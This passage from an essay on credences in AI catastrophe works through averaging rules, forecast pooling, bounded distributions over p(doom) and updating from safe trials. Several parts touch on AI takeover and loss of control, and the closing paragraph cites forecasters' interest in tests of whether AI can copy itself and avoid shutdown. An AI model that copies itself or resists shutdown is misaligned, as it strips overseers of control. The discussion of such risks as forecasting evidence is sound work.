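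It is hard to say how much of this applies to doom. Dorst relies on a theorem by Dov Samet, which implies that the averaging rule can't hold for every claim unless a person is certain what their evidence supports. It can still hold for a particular claim. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain might think there is a 35% chance that their evidence supports 0.4, a 30% chance that it supports 0.5 and a 35% chance that it supports 0.6. The mean is 0.5, so the rule holds for rain. It must fail for some other claim, but that could be a claim about the evidence itself, so the theorem doesn't require the rule to fail for rain or doom.

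The rule can be repaired by letting p be the credence that the evidence would support once all doubt about what it supports had been removed. In the example with 0.7 and 0.6, removing the doubt turns 0.7 into 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. The person gives these weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is their credence. Critics have called this version both too strong and too weak. It allows two sycophants each to be 90% confident that the other has judged their shared evidence correctly.

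Even where the original rule fails, each person in these examples has one credence in the claim and should bet with it. Someone with a credence of 80% who doubts whether the evidence supports that number can reasonably draw a curve with a mean of 78%, but they still have a single credence of 80%.

### The cosmologist's 1 in 230

Most people who object to the averaging rule are not thinking of clocks. They object to what it does with small probabilities.

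In another example from the online discussion that Harriet comes from, a journalist asks a humble cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. He says he has no idea, but when pressed he gives a 1% chance that the probability is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, a 1% chance that it is between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on, up to a 1% chance that it is between 0.1 and 1. The median is 10⁻⁵⁰. A few days later, the newspaper reports that he puts the risk at 1 in 230, which is about the mean of his distribution if each 1% is spread evenly on a log scale.

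The journalist's arithmetic is right if he spreads each 1% evenly on a logarithmic scale. The average probability within the top band is then 0.39, so that band contributes 1% × 0.39 = 0.39%. The band below contributes a tenth as much, the next a hundredth, and the total is 0.434%, or 1 in 230. Nine-tenths of the risk comes from the 1% he gave to the top band.

The story's writer thinks nobody should act on this figure. Suppose an inventor has built a device that is certain to prevent a shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe, and the cosmologist has five minutes to decide whether to use it. Going by the mean, using the device would cut the risk from 1 in 230 to 1 in 1,000, but the writer would not press the button. The writer also worries that the rule gives claims higher probabilities because they are hard to disprove. We know enough about large asteroids to put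 the chance of a dinosaur-killing impact this century at around one in a million, while a shutdown by unseen beings gets 1 in 230 because nobody can rule it out.

If one of 100 sealed urns has 39 red balls in every 100 and the others have none, a ball drawn from an urn picked at random has a 0.39% chance of being red. The median urn has no red balls, but that isn't a reason to ignore the risk. The cosmologist is in the same position if he thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger is as high as 39%.

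He probably doesn't think so. As one commenter replied, the problem is the distribution he chose. He meant it to express total ignorance, but ignorance doesn't determine which distribution to use, and the mean of his depends almost entirely on the smallest probability he included. If he had spread his weight evenly over the powers of ten down to 10⁻¹⁰, the mean would have been 1 in 23, and if he had gone down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 2,300. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone with no information about a probability, has a mean of one half.

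A claim that unseen beings like to switch off universes is one of countless claims someone could invent, most of which must be false. That is a reason to give the top band far less than 1%, which deals with most of the worry about claims that are hard to disprove, but it doesn't justify giving the band 1% and then ignoring it.

The writer's other example is closer to AI policy. Charlie is 99% sure that AI risk is nonsense but gives a 1% credence to the argument that a giant data centre under construction will kill everyone. The writer says he would be crazy to order an air strike on it, at the risk of nuclear war. Charlie's credence in doom really is about 1% here, not a by-product of a vague range. He can accept that number and still refuse, because the strike would certainly kill people, it might start the war, and the builders might start again somewhere else. The averaging rule gives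 him a credence, but he still needs to compare the possible outcomes of each choice.

### One model, two averages

A similar dispute arose over a 2022 model of AI risk. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), had offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the risk from out-of-control AGI at 1.6%.

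The model takes its structure from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires six things to happen. For example, safe systems have to be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and a misbehaving system has to gain enough power to disempower nearly everyone. The essay's author asked 42 readers of online forums, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probability of each step given the ones before it. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave 18.7%. When the survey asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%. (These averages were already geometric means of odds, a measure explained below.)

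The author then had a computer pick one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. One low answer makes the product small, and high answers to the other questions can't raise it again, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. As a result, just over half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about one in twenty were 50% or more.

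The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%. The 1.6% is their geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability to odds, p/(1−p), multiplies the odds together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back to a probability. Averaging the log-odds and converting that average back to a probability gives the same result.

One commenter objected with an example about coins. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between a coin that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time, and then tosses the chosen coin. The chance of heads is 50%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is the square root of 0.99 × 0.01, or 9.95%. Tails also gets 9.95%, so the two add up to about 20% instead of 100%. This shows that the geometric mean shouldn't be used on probabilities, but the essay used it on odds. The odds of heads for the two coins are 99 and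 1/99, and their geometric mean is 1, which corresponds to the correct probability of 50%.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives the right answer here only because the example is symmetrical. In the commenter's other example, a player wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but the player has no idea which. The chance of winning is then either 1% or 49%, so the player's credence in winning should be 25%. The corresponding odds are 1/99 and 49/51, and their geometric mean is 0.0985, which is a probability of 9.0%.

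Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. With a 25% chance of winning, the expected gain is 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5 per round, so someone who played 1,000 rounds, with a new second coin picked at random each time, would gain about $5,000. Someone who believed the chance was 9.0% would expect to lose $11 per round and refuse to play.

A single value of 0, however little weight it has, also makes the geometric mean of odds 0 unless another value is exactly 1. The essay had to change answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% before using odds, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

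The author replied that both means are only summaries, that the preference for the geometric mean was weak, and that the essay's main point was the distribution. Planning for a moderate risk could be a mistake if the true risk is probably either very low or very high. The author compares this to a shop ordering trousers to fit the average number of human legs, which is slightly less than two.

The mean is the right number for the probability of a single event, even though it misleads the shop, which has no customer with the average number of legs. The essay borrows another example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The mean number of civilisations is five billion, but that is no reason to be surprised by an empty sky. The probability that the sky is empty is one half, which is itself the mean of 1 for one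 result of the coin and 0 for the other. Someone whose beliefs matched the 5,000 results could truthfully say that the risk is probably below 3%, but their credence in catastrophe would be 9.65%.

The results probably don't match anybody's beliefs, because picking each answer from a random respondent assumes that someone pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. Another commenter imagined Aida, who gives 10% for each of the six steps, and Bjorn, who gives 99%. Their overall risks are one in a million and 94%. Someone who thinks one of them is right, but can't tell which, should put the risk at 47%. Shuffling their answers step by step gives a mean of only 2.6%, because most of the shuffled chains contain several of Aida's 10% answers.

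The essay called this the strongest argument against the method, but judged the survey answers close enough to independent. They were not independent enough for the mean. When the essay kept each respondent's six answers together, the arithmetic mean was about 17.3%, so the shuffling alone had removed almost half the estimated risk.

### Pooling other people's forecasts

The 1.6% is confusing partly because the model represents uncertainty about AI by combining 42 people's opinions. The proof of the averaging rule covers one person's weights on mutually exclusive possibilities. It does not settle how to combine different people's forecasts into one, which is known as pooling.

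Other people's forecasts are evidence, and how to use them depends on how the forecasters reached them. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, gives an example in which every kind of average fails. Two experts each start at 50%, collect independent evidence and end up at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by 3 to 1, so their combined evidence favours it by 9 to 1, and someone who hears from both should be at 10%. If the experts had instead started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. Averaging either the probabilities or the log odds gives 25% in both cases.

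The post recommends the arithmetic mean as a rule of thumb. It is exactly right for someone who believes that one expert has taken everything into account, that the others have nothing to add, and that there is no way to tell which expert that is. It also keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean is one third for each event, which adds up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for each, which adds up to only 97.4%.

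If these figures were scaled up to sum to 100%, as a commenter suggested, the pooled probability of A would be 32.5% if the experts were asked only about A, but 33.3% if they were also asked about B and C.

The geometric mean of odds nevertheless has the better record in forecasting. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, so lower is better. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores to 0.116 and 0.122, which was a bigger difference than the type of average made.

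One reason averaging log-odds can beat averaging probabilities may be that confident forecasters often know more. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watch the same situation develop but forecast at different times. Those who forecast later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, and averaging log-odds gives extreme probabilities more weight. In the simulation, averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities.

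Extreme forecasts can also be mistakes. If one expert says 10% and another says one in a trillion, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean of odds is about one in three million, so a single overconfident expert can bring the geometric mean close to zero. The arithmetic mean can instead be pulled too high by a single forecast. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person says one in 10, the arithmetic mean is about one in 100.

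Supporters of the geometric mean also point out that it makes a group respond to evidence as a single reasoner would. For example, two forecasters at 50% and 10% might learn something that triples the odds of the event. If they pool first, the geometric mean of odds gives 25%, and tripling the odds raises this to 50%. If they update first, they move to 75% and 25%, and pooling again gives 50%. With the arithmetic mean, the order changes the result, which is 56% if they pool first and 50% if they update first.

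This argument does not apply to one person's beliefs. If the 50% and the 10% come from two models that someone finds equally plausible, the new evidence also changes how plausible each model is. The evidence fits the 50% model better, so Bayes' rule raises that model's weight from 0.5 to 0.625. The updated credence is 0.625 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 0.25, or 56%, the same as averaging first and then updating. With the arithmetic mean, the two orders give different results only if the person keeps the weights equal, which they have no reason to do once the evidence favors one model.

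The choice makes a large difference for surveys of p(doom). The five imaginary researchers who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80% have a mean of 20%, a median of 5% and a geometric mean of odds of 8.3%. Someone who is sure that exactly one of them understands the problem, but has no idea which, should say 20%. Someone who thinks all five have weighed much the same evidence with some skill might reasonably go lower, and the Metaculus result partly supports this. But that result comes from questions with known answers, so it can't show whether the person who said 80% about doom is the best informed of the five or the most mistaken.

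## What a normal distribution centred near 80% implies

By the averaging rule, the credence behind "a normal distribution centred near 80%, and wide" is the mean of the curve. A full bell curve is symmetrical, so its mean is at its centre, here about 80%, but it also extends below 0% and above 100%, where no probability can lie. Anyone who takes the phrase literally has to decide how to handle those impossible values, and some reasonable choices bring the credence below 70%.

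### The part of the curve above 100%

The share of the curve above 1 depends on its standard deviation. Here "width" means the standard deviation of the bell curve as the speaker states it, and "spread" means the standard deviation of p once the curve fits between 0 and 1. The centre, 0.8, is 0.2 below the upper limit, so 2.3% of the curve lies above 1 with a width of 0.1, 15.9% with a width of 0.2, and 25.2% with a width of 0.3. The lower limit hardly matters, since only 0.4% of the curve is below 0 even with a width of 0.3.

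The speaker could fairly reply that the bell curve was only a loose description and that nobody thinks a probability can be 119%. The looseness is harmless with a width of 0.1, but that curve is not very wide, with about two-thirds of its weight between 70% and 90%. Someone who wants to treat 40% as a serious possibility needs a width of about 0.2, and then the range that covers 95% of the curve runs from 41% to 119%.

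A true bell shape around 80% has to be narrow. A probability can't exceed 1, so a distribution symmetrical around 0.8 can't go below 0.6. If it also has a single peak at 0.8, its standard deviation can be at most about 0.115. Such a curve can be thought of as a stack of flat layers centred on 0.8, and the widest layer that fits, from 0.6 to 1, has that standard deviation. So "normal", "centred on 80%" and "wide" can't all be exactly true of a probability.

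### Cutting off the excess

The simplest remedy is to remove the parts of the curve below 0 and above 1, then scale up the rest until its area is 1 again. This gives a truncated normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.2, about 84.1% of the original area lies between 0 and 1, so the height of the remaining curve is multiplied by 1/0.841, or about 1.19.

The peak stays at 80% but the mean does not. The part of the curve between 0.6 and 1 is still symmetrical around 0.8. The tail below 0.6 used to have a matching tail above 1, and that tail has gone. The middle part holds 68.3% of the original curve and has a mean of 0.8, while the lower tail holds 15.9% and has a mean of about 0.495. The mean of what is left is therefore

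(0.683 × 0.8 + 0.159 × 0.495) / (0.683 + 0.159) ≈ 0.742.

For a general width σ, the formula is

mean = 0.8 − σ × [φ(b) − φ(a)] / [Φ(b) − Φ(a)], with a = −0.8/σ and b = 0.2/σ.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve (centre 0, width 1) at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The formula gives a mean of 79.4% for a width of 0.1, 74.3% for 0.2 and 67.6% for 0.3. The mean keeps falling as the width grows, to 59% at 0.5 and 52% at 1. A very wide bell curve is almost level between 0 and 1, so cutting it off at those points leaves a nearly flat distribution with a mean close to 50%.

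This is an odd result for someone who added "and wide" out of modesty, because expressing more uncertainty lowers their credence in doom. The effect is reversed for someone "centred near 20%", whose credence rises to about 26% with a width of 0.2. To have a credence of 80% with this kind of curve, the speaker has to move the centre. With a width of 0.2, the bell curve must be centred on about 90% before it is cut off at 0 and 1. With a width of 0.3, the centre would have to be about 112%, so the remaining curve would have no hump and would rise all the way to 1.

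Cutting the distribution off at 0 and 1 also makes it narrower than the speaker stated. A stated standard deviation of 0.2 becomes 0.159, and one of 0.3 becomes 0.212.

### Moving the excess to certainty

Another option is to move the weight above 1 to exactly 1, and the small amount below 0 to exactly 0. This changes the mean less, because the weight from above 1 still counts at the high end. With a width of 0.2, 15.9% of the weight lies above 1, by about 0.105 on average. Moving it to 1 therefore lowers the mean by 0.159 × 0.105, or 0.017, to 78.3%. With a width of 0.1 the mean is 79.9%, and with 0.3 it is 75.5%. The median stays at exactly 80%, since no value crosses 0.8.

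Moving the weight above 100% to exactly 100% creates a spike there. With a width of 0.2, the speaker gives only 1.2% of their weight to values of p between 99% and 100%, but 15.9% to exactly 100%, which would mean that catastrophe is certain. They may not realize they are giving certainty that much weight.

Certainty is a problem because evidence can't reduce it. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if doom isn't coming as if it is. By Bayes' rule, seeing that result divides the odds of doom by ten. A credence of 0.999 is odds of 999 to 1, so one such result reduces the odds to about 100 to 1, and three make them roughly even. But a credence of exactly 1 means infinite odds, which stay infinite when divided by ten. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million, even for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise you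 would remain unconvinced even if astronauts brought back samples of the cheese.

The speaker with the spike is in a somewhat better position, because their overall credence is 78% and the same test result would lower it to about 27%. The infinite odds apply only if p is 1. That value makes sense if p is the probability of doom given every fact that holds today, as in C's distribution. It doesn't make sense if p is the speaker's own credence after more research, because the speaker would then expect a one in six chance of becoming so sure of doom that no later discovery could change their mind, and sensible research doesn't produce that kind of certainty.

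A value of exactly 1 is often just rounding. Harriet's calculation used 1 for the model on which doom is "almost certain", and using 0.999 instead would change her total by only 0.005 percentage points. This rounding is safe for calculating her current credence, but not for updating that model later. The spike is different because it comes only from a bell curve that was too wide for the scale, not from any belief about AI.

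### Beta distributions

Instead of mending a bell curve, the speaker could choose a curve that fits between 0 and 1 from the start. The usual choice is the beta distribution, whose density at p is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1).

The two positive numbers a and b set its shape. If both are 1, the curve is flat. They have a simple meaning for a coin of unknown bias. Someone who starts with the flat curve adds 1 to a for each head they see and 1 to b for each tail. The mean is a/(a+b), and the square of the spread is

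mean × (1 − mean) / (a + b + 1).

With a mean of 0.8, the top of that fraction is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A spread of 0.1 therefore requires a + b + 1 = 0.16/0.01 = 16, so a + b = 15, and the mean of 0.8 divides this into a = 12 and b = 3. Beta(12, 3) has a clear hump. It describes the beliefs of someone who started with the flat curve and then saw 11 heads and 2 tails. It is slightly skewed, peaking at 11/13, or about 85%, but most people would accept it as "centred near 80%".

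With a spread of 0.2, a + b + 1 is 0.16/0.04 = 4, which gives Beta(2.4, 0.6). Because b is below 1, the exponent on (1 − p) is negative, so the density rises without limit as p approaches 1 instead of forming a bell. About 43% of the weight lies above 90%, 11% above 99%, and 10% below 50%. The median is 87%, but the long left tail pulls the mean down to 80%.

The hump disappears when b falls to 1. With a mean of 0.8, a is then 4 and the spread is √(0.16/6), or 0.163. Beta(4, 1) has the density 4p³, the same curve as for the person who saw a coin of unknown bias land heads three times in a row. Any beta distribution with a mean of 80% and a larger spread rises steeply towards 1. Above a spread of about 0.27, a is also less than 1, and the curve rises towards 0 as well. At a spread of 0.3, more than 40% of the probability is on values above 99%.

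A beta distribution with a mean of 80% can be wide, but it then describes someone who thinks doom is probably close to inevitable and allows that they may be badly wrong, rather than someone whose best guess for p is 80%. Some pessimists may hold this view, but they would be unlikely to describe it as a normal distribution.

The speaker might insist on a hump that peaks at 80%. Beta(13, 4) has this shape, with a spread of 0.1 and a mean of 13/17, or 76%. Beta(3, 1.5) also peaks at 80%, with a spread of 0.2 and a mean of two-thirds. No beta distribution that peaks at 80% has a spread as large as 0.3, because the curve approaches the uniform distribution, whose spread is 0.29, as the hump gets lower.

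### A normal curve on log-odds

A speaker who wants to use a bell curve can also put it on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). They run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so the curve doesn't have to be cut off at 0% and 100%. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. The speaker can centre a normal curve on 1.386 and convert each point back into a probability, which gives a logit-normal distribution.

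Half of the bell curve is above log-odds of 1.386 and half is below, so the median of p is 80%. The mean is lower, because equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.718, which raises the probability by 12 points, from 80% to 92%. Subtracting 1 lowers it by 20 points, to 60%. If the curve has a width of 2, moving one width up or down from 80% gives 97% or 35%.

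The mean is an average over the whole bell curve:

mean = (1/√(2π)) ∫ e^(−z²/2) / (1 + e^(−1.386 − σz)) dz.

Here z runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, and σ is the width on the log-odds scale. The integral has no general closed formula (Pirjol, 2026, *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution*), so one has to approximate it numerically. The mean is 76.1% for a width of 1 and 70.0% for a width of 2. The mean also falls below the median in an example from *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (Holmes, Arps and Reale, 2026), where the median is 73.1%, the width is 1 and the mean is 69.7%.

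These results can be checked using Pirjol's exact values of the integral, which exist wherever the centre on the log-odds scale is a whole-number multiple of the squared width. If the squared width equals the centre, the mean is 1 − ½e^(−centre/2). For a centre of 1.386, the width is then √1.386 = 1.18 and e^(−0.693) is one half, so the mean is 1 − ¼, or exactly 75%. This falls between the results for widths of 1 and 2.

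Converting the centre of the log-odds curve back to a probability gives the geometric mean of odds, the type of average used to get the 1.6% in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. That 1.6% was lower than the credence. For someone whose log-odds curve is centred on 80%, the geometric mean is higher than the credence, by 4 points at a width of 1 and by 10 at a width of 2. In both cases the credence is closer to 50% than the geometric mean is.

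"Centred" is especially ambiguous on the log-odds scale. With a width of 1, the curve for p has its mean at 76%, its median at 80% and its peak at 90%. With a width of 2, the peak is at 99.5%. Someone who wants a credence of 80% should centre the log-odds curve on 84% if the width is 1, or on about 90% if the width is 2.

Still, this version comes closest to what the speaker said. It is a normal distribution in log-odds, it can be as wide as they like, and it gives no weight to exactly 0% or 100%. Its main drawback is that few people have an intuition for a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. It is easier to understand as a claim that the odds could well be nearly three times higher or lower.

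### The largest possible spread

There is a limit to how wide any distribution with a mean of 80% can be, whatever its shape. Since p lies between 0 and 1, p² is never larger than p. The mean of p² is therefore at most the mean of p, which is 0.8. The variance is the square of the spread, and it equals the mean of p² minus the square of the mean, so

Var(p) = E[p²] − 0.8² ≤ 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16,

where E stands for the mean. The spread can be at most √0.16 = 0.4. To reach it, p² must equal p wherever there is any weight, and only 0 and 1 satisfy that. With a mean of 0.8, the weights must then be 20% on 0 and 80% on 1, which is C's distribution.

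For a credence m, the same argument limits the standard deviation to √(m(1−m)), which is 0.5 for a credence of 50%, 0.22 for 95% and 0.10, or 10 points, for 99%. If someone says "99%, give or take 20 points" and the 20 points are a standard deviation, the two figures can't both be right.

The limit is lower for a distribution with a single hump. If its mean and peak are both at 0.8, its standard deviation is at most 0.23. The distribution that reaches this limit has 20% of its weight spread evenly below 0.8 and 80% spread evenly above it, so its graph is low and flat up to 0.8, then high and flat from there to 1.

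The widest possible distribution over a probability puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1. Its standard deviation is 0.5, compared with 0.29 for the flat distribution, which one might expect to describe the least informed person. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) lists this among the defects of variance as a measure of ignorance. Someone with the widest distribution is sure that the matter is already decided, so making the spread as large as possible is a poor way to say "I have no idea", although people sometimes take very wide distributions to mean that.

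### How much of the uncertainty is about p

The figure 0.16 also measures how uncertain doom itself is. Let Y be 1 if doom occurs and 0 if it doesn't. With a credence of 0.8, Y has a mean of 0.8. Its distance from the mean is 0.2 with probability 0.8 and 0.8 with probability 0.2, so its variance is

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

Now suppose someone learns the value of p. If they then give doom a credence of p, the variance of Y becomes p(1−p), by the same calculation. On average, the variance that remains is E[p(1−p)] = E[p] − E[p²]. The variance of p is E[p²] − 0.64. Adding these cancels E[p²] and leaves E[p] − 0.64 = 0.16. In other words,

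0.16 = E[p(1−p)] + Var(p).

The total stays at 0.16 for every distribution with a mean of 80%. A larger spread only moves more of the uncertainty from the first term into the second. For a spread of 0.2, Var(p) is 0.04, so a quarter of the variance comes from not knowing p, and the other three-quarters would remain even if someone revealed it. Because the share depends on the square of the spread, it grows quickly:

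| Spread | Var(p) | E[p(1−p)] | Share due to not knowing p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 100% |

The safety test from the discussion of future credences would remove a quarter of a forecast's expected squared error. It would move a credence of 0.8 down by 0.4 (probability 0.2) or up by 0.1 (probability 0.8), so the future credence has a variance of 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A forecaster who states 80% now has an expected squared error, or Brier score, of 0.16. A forecaster who waits for the result will state either 40% or 90%, which gives an expected score of 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.12.

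Machine learning researchers use this split to work out why a classifier's prediction is uncertain. In *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) describe Var(p) as the expected reduction in squared error from learning p. They call it epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and they call E[p(1−p)] aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) applies the same formulas to each category a classifier can assign.

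Researchers can test whether Var(p) tracks a classifier's lack of knowledge, but nobody can run a comparable test on a person's distribution for AI catastrophe. Sale and colleagues trained five neural networks on pictures of clothing and then showed them handwritten digits. The variance between the networks' probabilities was a good guide to which pictures were unfamiliar: given one picture of each kind, it was higher for the digit about 88% of the time.

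The names can also mislead when applied to AI catastrophe. The 0.12 is what would remain after learning p, and it is due to chance only if p is an objective chance. If p is the speaker's credence after a weekend of reading, most of the 0.12 may be ignorance that more research would remove. If p is the probability that each model of the world implies, the 0.12 may include uncertainty about everything the models leave out.

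The quarter also depends on measuring uncertainty by squared error. A common alternative is entropy, the average information, in bits, that one would gain by learning the outcome. A credence of 80% has an entropy of 0.72 bits. B puts half the weight on 0.6 and half on 1, so learning p would leave 0.97 bits if p is 0.6 and none if p is 1, or 0.49 on average. By this measure, about a third of B's uncertainty comes from not knowing p, whereas squared error gives a quarter for the same spread of 0.2.

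Both measures give the same total uncertainty to everyone whose credence is 80%, however much they know about p. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as counterintuitive for entropy, because a learner who knows nothing about a probability can get the same total as one who knows a great deal about it. This happens because the calculation reduces the distribution to its mean. For a single event, however, the averaging rule requires this result. The two learners are equally unsure of the outcome but differ in how much of that uncertainty they could remove by learning p.

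### The credence behind each version

Someone who hears "centred near 80%, and wide" can't work out the speaker's credence without knowing which measure of the centre is at 80%. If it is the mean, the credence is 80% however wide the distribution is. If it is the median, and nothing else is known about the shape, the credence could be anywhere from 40% (half the weight on 0% and half on 80%) to 90% (half on 80% and half on 100%).

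The shapes in this table narrow that down. They all give 80% or less, because there is four times as much room below 80% as above it. The lowest figure, 67%, is odds of 2 to 1, half the 4 to 1 that the speaker seemed to offer. The width is in units of log-odds for the log-odds rows and is the spread itself for the beta rows.

| What is at 80% | Shape | Width | Credence in doom | Spread of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
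| Mean | Any that fits between 0 and 1 | 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 | 80% | As stated |
| Peak | Normal, excess cut off | 0.1 | 79% | 0.09 |
| Peak | Normal, excess cut off | 0.2 | 74% | 0.16 |
| Peak | Normal, excess cut off | 0.3 | 68% | 0.21 |
| Peak | Beta | 0.1 | 76% | 0.10 |
| Peak | Beta | 0.2 | 67% | 0.20 |
| Median | Normal, excess moved to 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 80% | 0.10 |
| Median | Normal, excess moved to 0 and 1 | 0.2 | 78% | 0.17 |
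| Median | Normal, excess moved to 0 and 1 | 0.3 | 76% | 0.24 |
| Median | Normal on log-odds | 1 | 76% | 0.16 |
| Median | Normal on log-odds | 2 | 70% | 0.28 |

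## When the spread changes what to believe or do

A is certain that p, the probability of AI catastrophe, is 0.8. B is split evenly between 0.6 and 1, and C puts 80% on 1 and 20% on 0. All three agree on the price of a single bet on catastrophe, but they disagree when several events depend on the same p, or when someone can learn p or change it before choosing.

### Two events that share p

Suppose two companies each build a superintelligence, and each loses control of it with probability p. Suppose also that someone who knew p would learn nothing about one company from what happened at the other. That person would put the chance of both losing control at p². Someone who is unsure of p has to average p² over the distribution, which gives

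E[p²] = mean² + spread².

With a mean of 0.8, the chance that both companies fail is 64% for A, 68% for B and 80% for C. C is certain that both companies will have the same result, so for C the chance that both fail equals the chance that a given one fails.

The chance that at least one company loses control falls as the spread widens, from 96% for A to 92% for B and 80% for C. A wider spread therefore makes doom less likely if one failure is enough to cause it, but more likely if it takes two.

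In an example from an online discussion of such distributions, two friends are deciding whether to meet when either might have an infection. Each has it with the same unknown probability p, whose mean is 0.5. Meeting is worth 1 if both or neither are infected. It is worth −3 if exactly one is, because that person will infect the other. Staying at home is worth 0. The chance that exactly one is infected is

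2E[p(1−p)] = 2 × (0.25 − spread²).

If p has a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, most of the weight is near 0 or 1 and the spread is 0.46. The chance that exactly one friend is infected is 8.3%, so meeting is worth 0.917 × 1 − 0.083 × 3 = 0.67. If p has a Beta(20, 20) distribution, which is a narrow hump around one half, the spread is 0.08. The chance that exactly one friend is infected rises to 48.8%, and meeting is worth −0.95. The friends should meet in the first case and stay at home in the second, even though each has a 50% chance of being infected in both cases.

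### A risk that returns every decade

Two people can agree about the next ten years and disagree about the next fifty. Ines thinks the risk of doom is 20% in every decade. Jonas thinks it is either 0% or 40% in every decade, and finds these equally likely, so he also gives 20% for the coming one. Their probabilities of surviving five decades are

Ines: 0.8⁵ = 33%

Jonas: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6⁵ = 54%.

Jonas is more hopeful because each decade without doom would be evidence that the true rate is 0%. If the world keeps surviving, his estimate for the next decade falls from 20% to 15%, then to 11%, 7% and 5%. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) uses this effect to explain why people in experiments discount delayed rewards as if the risk of losing them fell over time. They would do so even if the risk were constant, as long as they didn't know how large it was.

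A journalist who wants to convert a p(doom) from one deadline to another therefore needs to know the spread. Compounding 20% per decade gives a 67% risk over fifty years, which is correct for Ines, but Jonas's credence is 46%. Ines and Jonas both assume that the rate stays the same for fifty years, which few people who worry about AI would accept.

### What a safe trial teaches

Jonas's falling estimates are an example of a general rule. Suppose people run a trial in which a catastrophe has probability p, and none occurs. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of p by 1 − p, the probability of a safe result at that value. If the mean was m and the spread was s, the new mean is

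E[p(1−p)] / E[1−p] = (m − m² − s²) / (1 − m) = m − s²/(1 − m).

The three people all start at 80%. After one safe trial, A stays at 80%, B drops to 60% and C drops to 0%. A's estimate doesn't change because A already knew the risk of each trial. B and C can rule out p = 1, since it would have made a catastrophe certain.

There are no such trials for AI doom. A comparable one would need another civilisation that built the same kind of superintelligence under the same conditions. People have observed only weaker systems, and each was a trial only of the dangers it was capable of causing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) judge in *Technology Speed Limits* that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. But if a takeover needs abilities that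 none of those systems had, the absence of significant harm so far is almost as probable in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario to show how little we might learn from a period without catastrophe. The scenario takes the AI Futures Project's judgment that there is a 75% chance of catastrophe during the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything. The danger grows with capability, and Gan assumes that three-quarters of it falls in the last three months. Fifteen months without a catastrophe would therefore lower the probability only to about 65%. That drop would come from having got through part of the danger, not from learning that the rest is smaller than people thought.

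Indirect evidence can partly substitute for a trial, as long as it is more probable in some of a person's possible worlds than in others. Suppose an experiment on today's models gives a result that is three times as probable in the less dangerous of a person's two worlds as in the more dangerous one. B's probability of catastrophe would fall from 80% to 70%, and C's would fall to 57%. A's would not change, because A has only one world.

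Forecasters have tried to identify such evidence in advance. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the most useful questions was whether, by 2030, METR (a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that AI can do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Theoretical arguments mostly did not persuade the sceptical forecasters, but they said real demonstrations would change their minds. The concerned forecasters said they would worry less if years of progress produced no such abilities.

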